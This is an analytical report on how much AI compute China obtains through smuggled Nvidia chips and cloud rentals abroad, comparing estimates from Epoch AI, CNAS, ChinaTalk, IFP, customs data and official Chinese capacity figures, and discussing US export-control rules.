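The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS calculated that the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, and several may advertise the same ones.

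The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

From this reporting, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when fewer journalists covered the market. Following CNAS, it assumes that each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If both ranges are lognormal, the middle values for 2024 are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, for a total of about 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 143,000. The average estimate is higher still, because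 a few sellers near the top of the range raise the average more than small sellers lower it.

The range for each seller spans a factor of almost 60, so this side is no more exact than the other. It may also count some chips twice, since a broker who buys from another broker reports the same chips as a new sale. Demand was high enough to absorb such volumes. According to Quartz, Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China, but they may never have obtained the chips.

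### Blending the two sides

The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging the draws mixes those values into more of the results.

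Averaging also narrows the interval. A very low draw from one side is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other, so the blend is rarely very low. Its lower bound is 290,000, above both sides' lower bounds of 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower interval would be justified if the two sides had unrelated errors, but five of the reported cases appear on both lists, and both estimates draw on the same newspaper investigations. If the true total is 200,000, both estimates are too high, and averaging them doesn't correct the error. An interval of 180,000 to 2.3 million, the lowest and highest bounds of the two sides, would be more cautious.

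Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion model leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Agreement with earlier estimates

CNAS estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk counted these as 140,000 H100e and added its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e (interval 193,500 to 1.3 million). The next table uses Epoch AI's version of the CNAS estimate, which has slightly fewer chips and, because it accounts for some of them being A100s, much less compute.

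| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

A little over half of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled compute for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count. The rest comes from the mix of chips, since Epoch AI assumes about equal numbers of Blackwell and older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

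These figures all lie well within each other's intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built its 2025 simulation on a similar one. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Supermicro indictment and the same Financial Times report on sales in 2025. Contributors to the two earlier estimates also gave Epoch AI feedback on its work. If CNAS's guess about the volume per seller is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

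Estimates of smuggled chips depend heavily on a few pieces of information. For example, before the Supermicro indictment became public, ChinaTalk's median national estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound because of the charges, which the defence disputes, and the median rose 30% to 312,000.

More recently, Grunewald (2026) wrote in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute. By ChinaTalk's figures, their share is about 53%. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so his view isn't independent either.

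### Customs records

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on sellers or on an assumed detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers have less reason to hide controlled chips from Chinese customs than from Malaysian customs, which could explain why only China recorded them.

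At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. If the importers declared resale prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, it would be 90,000 to 120,000. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because two customs services can value the same goods differently or disagree about which country they came from, and not every server contains AI chips. But the records cover only one route, so they could miss chips smuggled through others. They make a total in the low hundreds of thousands plausible, but aren't enough to tell whether it is 300,000 or a million. Some of these servers may be the ones in the Megaspeed or Supermicro cases, so adding the $3.2 billion to the reported cases could count them twice.

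Estimates based on tracing individual shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 such chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

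### Cases since April 2026

Several more cases have become public since Epoch AI made its estimate. In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. With eight chips in each server, that is about $35,000 a chip, so $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The true figure in H100e is probably lower, because some of the servers allegedly contained A100s.

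Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the case involves 130 Blackwell servers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*, citing The New York Times, reports 74. At eight chips a server, that is either about 1,000 chips or about 600.

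Business Today reported in *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* that 22 servers Dell had sold to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, ended up at a company in Shanghai. This is new evidence for about 176 of the 10,000 chips that Epoch AI's table lists under Aperia, which denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Korea JoongAng Daily reports more than $800 million of deliveries to a Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, which are probably mostly the same goods. An import into Malaysia isn't evidence of smuggling into China. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Megaspeed rented them to Chinese companies, as it has done with other chips,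 they belong in the estimate of rented compute. China's total would be similar either way, as long as nobody counts the same chips as both smuggled and rented.

Cases about shipments before 2026 shouldn't be added to the 660,000, because Epoch AI's model already allows for unreported smuggling, including about 400,000 H100e on the diversion side. The Earthmade case would account for around 2% of that. Such discoveries would justify a higher estimate only if they kept coming in greater numbers than the assumed detection rate implies. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* also notes that investigations like the current ones can end without charges.

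### What bans do to smuggling and to the evidence

A ban gives Chinese buyers a reason to look for illegal supply. The best recent example is the licence requirement that stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July, with one seller reportedly handling almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the total to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Over three months, that is about 15,000 H100e a month, slightly more than Chinese companies had been buying legally as H20s in an average month.

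It is harder to show that the ban caused this trade. Epoch AI estimates that about 52,000 H100e were smuggled in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban. The Financial Times figure is lower, although it covers only sales that reporters could document. Blackwell chips also became widely available in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 2024 and 2025 the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds and the average smuggled chip became almost twice as powerful, so their total compute tripled. The average chip would have become more powerful even without an H20 ban.

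Part of the increase also comes from an assumption. For the months of the ban, Epoch AI raised the upper limit on a seller's volume to the equivalent of 40,000 chips a year, to allow for very large sellers such as the one in the Financial Times report. The model therefore isn't evidence that the ban increased smuggling. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in July 2025, when Washington promised to license the H20 again. Epoch AI doesn't know whether demand recovered after Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

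Bans also bring more enforcement, which produces the cases used to estimate smuggling. By the US government's count, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today. A rise in reported cases may reflect more enforcement as much as more smuggling. Suppose that smugglers move 400,000 H100e in each of two years, and that investigators find 15% of it in the first year and 30% in the second. The amount found doubles from 60,000 to 120,000 H100e. A researcher who assumes a constant detection rate of 25% would conclude that smuggling had doubled from 240,000 to 480,000 H100e, although it had not changed.

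Prosecutors also bring smuggling cases late. The Earthmade charges came about two years after the last alleged shipments, and the Supermicro charges came almost a year after the deliveries of April and May 2025. Estimates based on these cases will therefore understate smuggling in the most recent year, and will tend to rise as prosecutors bring more cases.

Enforcement can reduce the flow too. Malaysia has required permits for exporting American AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 its customs service announced the seizure of 30 servers, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the servers to a group behind five smuggling attempts, with seizures worth over $25 million in total. Seized chips don't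 reach China, so estimates of smuggled chips should exclude them. The seizures' total value is less than 1% of the gap in the 2024 and 2025 trade data, so they have little effect on supply unless they deter other smugglers.

Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, so it doesn't show whether smuggling has risen or fallen since. The US has loosened its rules on the H200, and investigators have disrupted some large smuggling operations. Both changes should reduce smuggling. But legal H200s can replace smuggled chips only if they get into China, and in November about 600,000 were reportedly still in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

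## Estimates of compute rented outside China

Rented compute is the least certain part of China's supply. Legal imports appear in Nvidia's accounts, and court cases document some of the smuggling. But when ByteDance rents H100s in Malaysia, Nvidia has made a lawful sale to a company outside China, and only the cloud company and ByteDance know how many chips the contract covers.

Cloud companies rarely disclose their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The U.S. government lacked the figures too. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. Databases of chip owners don't provide the figures either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that every hyperscaler except Meta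 rents out some of its chips, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether rentals or the companies' own products use more of them.

Some individual deals become public. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Those chips equal about 38,000 H100e. ByteDance has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from the company Aolani since February 2025 and later arranged to use Blackwell chips there, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026).

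### ChinaTalk's count of known projects

ChinaTalk listed the projects it knew of, gave each a range of possible sizes and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In outline, the calculation is

rented compute = compute in known projects × multiplier for undiscovered access

ChinaTalk's list starts with large clusters abroad that each serve a single Chinese company. The most important is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where Oracle supplies ByteDance. ChinaTalk then added Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, which it estimated from tender documents and news reports. It used a narrow range for a few sites with confirmed chip counts, such as those used by the Chinese company INF Tech. The simulation's median is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

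Southeast Asia contributes most of the total, and ChinaTalk calls the Johor cluster the biggest variable. The multiplier may matter as much because it applies to every project. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.5 would raise the estimate by 25%. Better reporting on Johor can't settle the multiplier, because it depends on unreported deals. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers repeatedly asking for access from neoclouds (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), but couldn't find out how many neoclouds agreed.

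ChinaTalk's published range for remote access is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk considers this its most uncertain category, but the top of the range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

### Why 9 million is a ceiling

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, worked from the opposite direction and asked how much compute anyone could rent. Her calculation uses Epoch AI's ownership data:

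1. Start with the roughly 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and the end of 2025.
2. Remove chips sold to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million.
3. Remove the compute set aside for American frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, which leaves about 11 million.
4. Sort through the owners that Epoch AI doesn't name individually, which leaves about 9 million.

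The third step removes about 5 million H100e, which agrees with other evidence. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about 2.8 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, also from Epoch AI, includes a guess that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. Google's TPUs alone came to almost 4 million H100e, so DeepMind's share would be around 2 million, and the three labs together would use a little under 5 million.

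The remaining 9 million is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have used, because it includes everyone else's compute. American banks and European start-ups rent some of it, and cloud companies use some for their own services. Some of it also wasn't available yet. Epoch AI's article assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, so only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025.

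King derives a lower figure of 670,000 H100e from reported Chinese rentals and considers it more likely if the reports are accurate. It would be about 7% of the rentable pool, compared with about 11% for ChinaTalk's estimate. King also writes that ChinaTalk's figure would raise China's compute by at least 80%, which implies that China had at most about 1.3 million H100e of its own. ChinaTalk's other three categories add up to 1.8 million, and on that basis rentals raise the total by 56%.

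### Growth during 2026 and the forecast for 2027

In late November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented compute was about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April. The share fell although the amount of rented compute did not. The new model estimates about 1.2 million rented H100e in clusters large enough for frontier training, which implies that China's total had risen to about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate.

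ChinaTalk also used Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres. Sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. DayOne operates two of them and Bridge Data Centres operates the third.

These additions cast doubt on the April estimate. If the rented total is now about 1.2 million and 700,000 arrived this year, about 500,000 were available at the start of 2026, which is below ChinaTalk's original range. The November figure leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer, which could explain some of the difference. ChinaTalk may also have counted some Johor capacity in April before the chips were installed.

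The power capacity of leased data centres offers a rough check. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese technology companies' overseas leasing would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies a little under 2 gigawatts now. At the rate Epoch AI uses for OpenAI, about 920,000 H100e per gigawatt, that capacity could support up to about 1.8 million H100e. This is closer to an upper limit, because some of the leased space may still be empty or contain ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* also counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres being built in Malaysia, but this is weaker evidence of Chinese leasing because the operators could rent them to anyone.

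Rimjhim Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that rentals could reach a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The last two rows of the table show the amounts behind these shares, taken from ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

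| Estimate | Date | Rented compute (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower figure | End of 2025 | 670,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million | about 20% |
| IFP | 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| IFP | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

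The 2026 estimates of rented compute all fall between 1 and 1.2 million H100e. The rented share of total compute varies more, mainly because the estimates of compute inside China differ. The agreement on rentals is modest evidence that the range is right, since analysts have few reported projects to work from.

IFP made its forecast before the November rule and used it to argue for tighter limits on cloud access. It expected China to add 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 1.8 million from new rentals. If rentals stayed at 1 million instead, China would have 7 million in total, about a fifth less than the forecast. If they fell to zero, the total would still grow to 6 million, provided IFP's other assumptions held.

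### Distance and user data

ChinaTalk argued in April that delays over long distances probably kept Chinese companies from using compute rented outside China for large-scale training. A reader disputed this in a comment on the article, and the reader's argument is stronger. The chips in a training run exchange results only with other chips in the same cluster, so engineers in Beijing can send the data and code to Johor beforehand and copy the finished model back. A signal takes about 45 milliseconds to make the round trip, which hardly matters in a run that lasts for weeks. Distance would be a serious problem if a company tried to split one run between Johor and China.

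Chinese companies have also trained models this way. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. In November, ChinaTalk itself counted rented clusters as training compute and estimated that they make up a third of the compute China can use for the most advanced models. This is higher than their share of China's total compute because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

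China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to using compute rented overseas than network delay, which would be barely noticeable in a chatbot. A company can train on public text in Malaysia without exporting anyone's personal data, but training on Chinese users' conversations there, or answering their questions from Johor, would send that data out of the country. Compute rented abroad is therefore better suited to training a model's basic capabilities and serving customers outside China than to serving users at home.

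Some of the rented compute may not be used to build AI models. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If ByteDance uses part of the Johor sites to choose videos for TikTok users, that compute belongs in a count of what Chinese companies use, but it would add to China's capacity to train models only if ByteDance switched the chips to training.

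### How much the November rule could remove

Chinese companies had already started to lose overseas compute before the rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. If those were B200s, the lease would have supplied about 250,000 H100e, a fifth of the rented total. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November revealed that BIS had returned the applications without action. Those chips would have provided roughly as much compute as China rents in total.

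The effect of the rule depends on the share of rented compute that it stops. ChinaTalk's model names three influences on that share, which can be combined in a simple formula:

share stopped = share the rule covers × (1 − share BIS licenses) × (1 − share that continues illegally)

According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers nearly all the visible clusters that Chinese companies rent for frontier work. The share that BIS will license and the share that will continue illegally are unknown. Suppose the rule covers 95% of this compute, BIS licenses a fifth of the covered compute, and 30% of the rest continues illegally. The rule would then stop about 53% of the rented compute. If BIS also accepted that a third of the covered compute was for recommender systems, which the rule exempts, that share would drop to about 35%.

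ChinaTalk measures the result by how many months later China reaches a given amount of compute in large clusters. By the end of 2028, each additional ten percentage points that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay. At that rate, the two examples would give delays of about six and four months. Uncertainty about the rule's reach accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

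The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch. At the B200 prices that Epoch AI assumes, and after allowing for networking, that amount would buy 2.4 to 3.6 million H100e. IFP had expected rentals to grow by only 1.8 million. Jefferies' figure doesn't measure Chinese demand alone, because the rule also affects other customers in Southeast Asia and Brazil. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, a German market report, cites an analyst at the bank UBS who estimates that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk. Jefferies' forecast is 9% to 13% of annual data centre revenue at the October quarter's rate, so the two banks roughly agree.

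Tencent's Martin Lau told investors on 18 November that developing new models would take longer in the short term, according to *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), another German market report. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with its operations. Lin also cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who considers Moonshot and Alibaba more dependent on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers.

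These statements are weak evidence of how much compute has been lost. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect. The 90-day grace period for existing services was still running, so the rule had not yet required any data centre to stop, though some may have cut off customers early. American companies had also begun to block Chinese developers from training on their models' answers, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to affect some Chinese labs sooner than the compute limits will.

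### Where the chips go instead

Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue because the backlog of demand was large enough. Sellers seem to be acting on that assumption. Akshita Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays CNBC's report that sellers were looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have rented to Chinese companies. The sellers had also told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying, which goes further than the rule requires.

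If customers elsewhere rent the chips that Chinese companies lose, the world's supply stays the same and only its division between countries changes. The projected world total at the end of 2026 is 53 million H100e, and IFP's figure for China is 4.6 million, about 1.1 million of it rented. If Chinese companies lost half of their rentals this way, their share of the world's compute would fall from 8.7% to 7.6%. A count by ownership would show no change, because it never included these chips in China's share.

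Moving the chips may take time. *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia asked its partners to stop delivering servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A new buyer needs a building with enough power, while the data centres that lost Chinese tenants may have power but too few chips. An estimate based on Nvidia's sales would miss a temporary drop in usable compute, because it counts chips that are still waiting for a site.

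Chinese companies could also move their rentals to American data centres, which the rule doesn't cover. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has few other tools to restrict access there, even when the company that buys the chips has a foreign parent. A researcher who tracked only Southeast Asia would then record a loss even though China's access had recovered.

### What customer records could add

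Besides the monthly reports on shipments, BIS will now receive licence applications from operators that want to continue serving large Chinese customers. It could add up the large rentals from these applications and would need a multiplier only for companies that hide or stay below the threshold. BIS may never publish the total, but the House disclosure about ByteDance and Alibaba shows that such figures can reach the public through Congress.

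Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires partners to provide at least 51% of their services to customers outside China and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system. The first requirement would give estimators an upper limit of 49% on the share of each partner's services that goes to customers in China, which helps little if the true share is 10%. Tracking could help separate rented chips from smuggled ones by showing whether chips are still in Malaysia, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

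The public evidence may get worse at the same time. While renting was lawful, Chinese institutions could publish tenders and companies could talk about their contracts, and ChinaTalk built its estimate from that kind of material. Companies that rent without a licence will avoid leaving such records and may go through intermediaries. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, whose missing chips figure in the smuggling estimates, also rents to Chinese companies. Megaspeed told reporters that its business was lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). If more rentals pass through companies like this, estimators will have to guess what share of those rentals investigators find, as they already do for smuggled chips.

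## Checks from workloads, official statistics and model files

Most estimates of China's compute rely on overlapping sources, so their agreement proves little. Evidence that doesn't start from counting chips is a better test. Analysts have estimated how much work China's AI services do, the Chinese government publishes its own compute totals, and one researcher has found traces of Nvidia hardware in models that Chinese companies released.

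### How many chips the work needs

A day after its count of chips, ChinaTalk published an estimate by a second writer, who asked how many chips China's AI services would need. The two writers didn't share their numbers until both had finished. The second estimate has four steps:

1. Estimate how many H100e would have to run without a break to handle all of China's inference. The result is 237,000.
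2. Divide by 55%, because chips that serve users are busy only part of the time. This gives about 431,000.
3. Add 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Divide by 20%, the assumed share of all the chips China has obtained that is in use. This gives 2.8 million, almost identical to the supply-side count.

The first step adds up guesses about separate uses, the largest of which is business customers. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If each used only the minimum, together they used about 33 billion tokens an hour. The ChinaTalk writer assumes that an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so OpenAI's business customers needed at least 41,000 H100e. The writer added other American suppliers largely by intuition and put China at 40% of the US level, or 50,000 H100e, with a plausible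 range of 20,000 to 70,000. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need about 1,000 H100e. Recommender systems (30,000) and a category for surveillance, military and other uses (45,000) make up almost a third of the total, and the writer is least confident in the surveillance and military category.

ChinaTalk's training estimate starts from DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 hours to train. ChinaTalk raises this by half, on the assumption that Chinese developers under-report, and uses the result to estimate the training runs of about 20 organisations, which total 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e chips.

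The fourth step matters most. ChinaTalk considers it plausible that anywhere from 10% to 30% of the fleet is in use. The last column of the table shows a different calculation, explained below.

| Share of the fleet in use | Total from 558,000 H100e in service | Total from 271,000 H100e running |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

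The match with the supply-side count is therefore weak confirmation. That count has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and any share from about 12% to 31% would have put the demand estimate inside it. The writer calls the sensitivity "dire" and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The calculation may also allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but applies it to the 558,000, which already includes idle chips. About 271,000 chips are running at a given moment, 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published result. The published figure avoids this problem if the 20% is read as the share of purchased chips that have gone into service, but then four fifths of China's compute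 would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for work. That is hard to believe of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent, since they usually pay for rented chips whether they use them or not.

Official usage figures point to another weak assumption. *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026) reports that China's daily token use rose from over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and reached 140 trillion in March 2026. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 5.2 million H100e running around the clock. That is 22 times ChinaTalk's figure for inference and nearly twice its estimate of China's total compute.

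Chips can serve tokens much faster than that. Ant Group's H20s each generated up to 714 tokens a second when running DeepSeek-R1. If as many chips again were processing prompts, the average across both groups was about 1.3 million tokens per H20-hour, or 8.6 million per H100e-hour. At that rate, serving the official total would take about 490,000 H100e, still twice ChinaTalk's figure. That equals 3.2 million H20s, more than twice as many as Chinese customers bought. The official count therefore probably includes many tokens that take less compute, such as those in prompts or from small models. Without a published breakdown of token types, chip estimates based on token counts can be wrong by a factor of ten.

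Workload counts are also limited when supply changes suddenly, because companies that lose chips serve fewer requests or switch to smaller models, and the measured work shrinks to fit the compute they still have. Demand forecasts have the opposite problem, because they estimate what Chinese companies would like to run, whether or not governments let them have the chips. ChinaTalk calculated that if inference grew fivefold in 2026, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year, while the Institute for Progress expected it to have 4.6 million.

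### The government's totals

China's National Data Administration reported that the country's AI computing capacity reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. People's Daily Online's *中国のAI演算能力規模が世界2位に 報告書* (2026) adds that the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, known as half precision. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.99 petaflops, so

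1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100s

ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, which excludes rented compute, is about 1.8 million H100e. The official total differs from it by only 12%, but the two may not cover the same chips. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count is about 1.4 million. The official total lies between these two counts, so it is plausible whether or not officials include smuggled chips. The official total may also include chips sold before 2022, which the chip counts leave out, or exclude chips that companies have bought but not installed.

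Earlier and later figures help show how far to trust the one for December 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported a capacity of 788 exaflops (one exaflop is a thousand petaflops) for June 2025, according to Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. It reported 1,882 exaflops for March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 for June 2026, the newest figure (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). 谷 (2025) reports a separate count by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. The conversions below assume that every figure refers to 16-bit numbers, as the one for December 2025 does.

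| Date | Counted by | Exaflops | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IDC and Inspur | 725 | 0.73 million |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | Data administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase equal to about 810,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied 530,000 H100 equivalents in the whole of that year and smuggling supplied 480,000. For new chips to account for the increase, about four fifths of a year's supply from these two sources, China's largest, would have had to go into service in six months. The ministry's total had grown by only 40 exaflops in the previous three months. The jump would be easier to explain if the ministry had started counting more existing capacity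 than if it came from new installations. The reported number of server racks also rose by 27% in those six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 exaflops for 2025, two thirds of the official total.

Growth has been steadier since then, at about 300 exaflops a quarter, equivalent to 300,000 H100s. This agrees well with the production estimates. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 averages 220,000 H100 equivalents a quarter, which leaves 80,000 for smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips and licensed imports.

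The larger recent estimates are higher than the official series. If it keeps growing at the same pace, the official total would reach about 2.7 million H100s by late November 2026. ChinaTalk's latest estimates imply that about 4.8 million H100e were inside China by then. The Institute for Progress' forecast implies 3.6 million at the end of the year, against an official total of about 2.8 million. Officials could be missing smuggled chips and uninstalled ones, while the chip counts could include some that failed or never reached a data centre. The official series is some reason to prefer the lower estimates, but not a strong one while its definition is unknown.

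Xinhua also reports that the country's computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4% in June 2026. This rate may measure how many racks are occupied rather than how much capacity is in use, and it seems to cover ordinary data centres too. If 71.4% of AI capacity had been busy at any moment, about 1.6 million H100s would have been running, six times as many as ChinaTalk's estimate implies. The national average also hides differences between AI computing centres. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, found that their use varies widely, especially among those built by local governments and state-owned investors.

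### Lists of data centres

Outsiders could check a national total much more easily if they had the list of sites behind it. Chinese officials have at least part of such a list, since a national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that the platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops in December 2025. If the two figures cover the same kinds of compute, that is 54% of the national total for the end of that year. The rest presumably comes from surveys or reports from companies and local governments.

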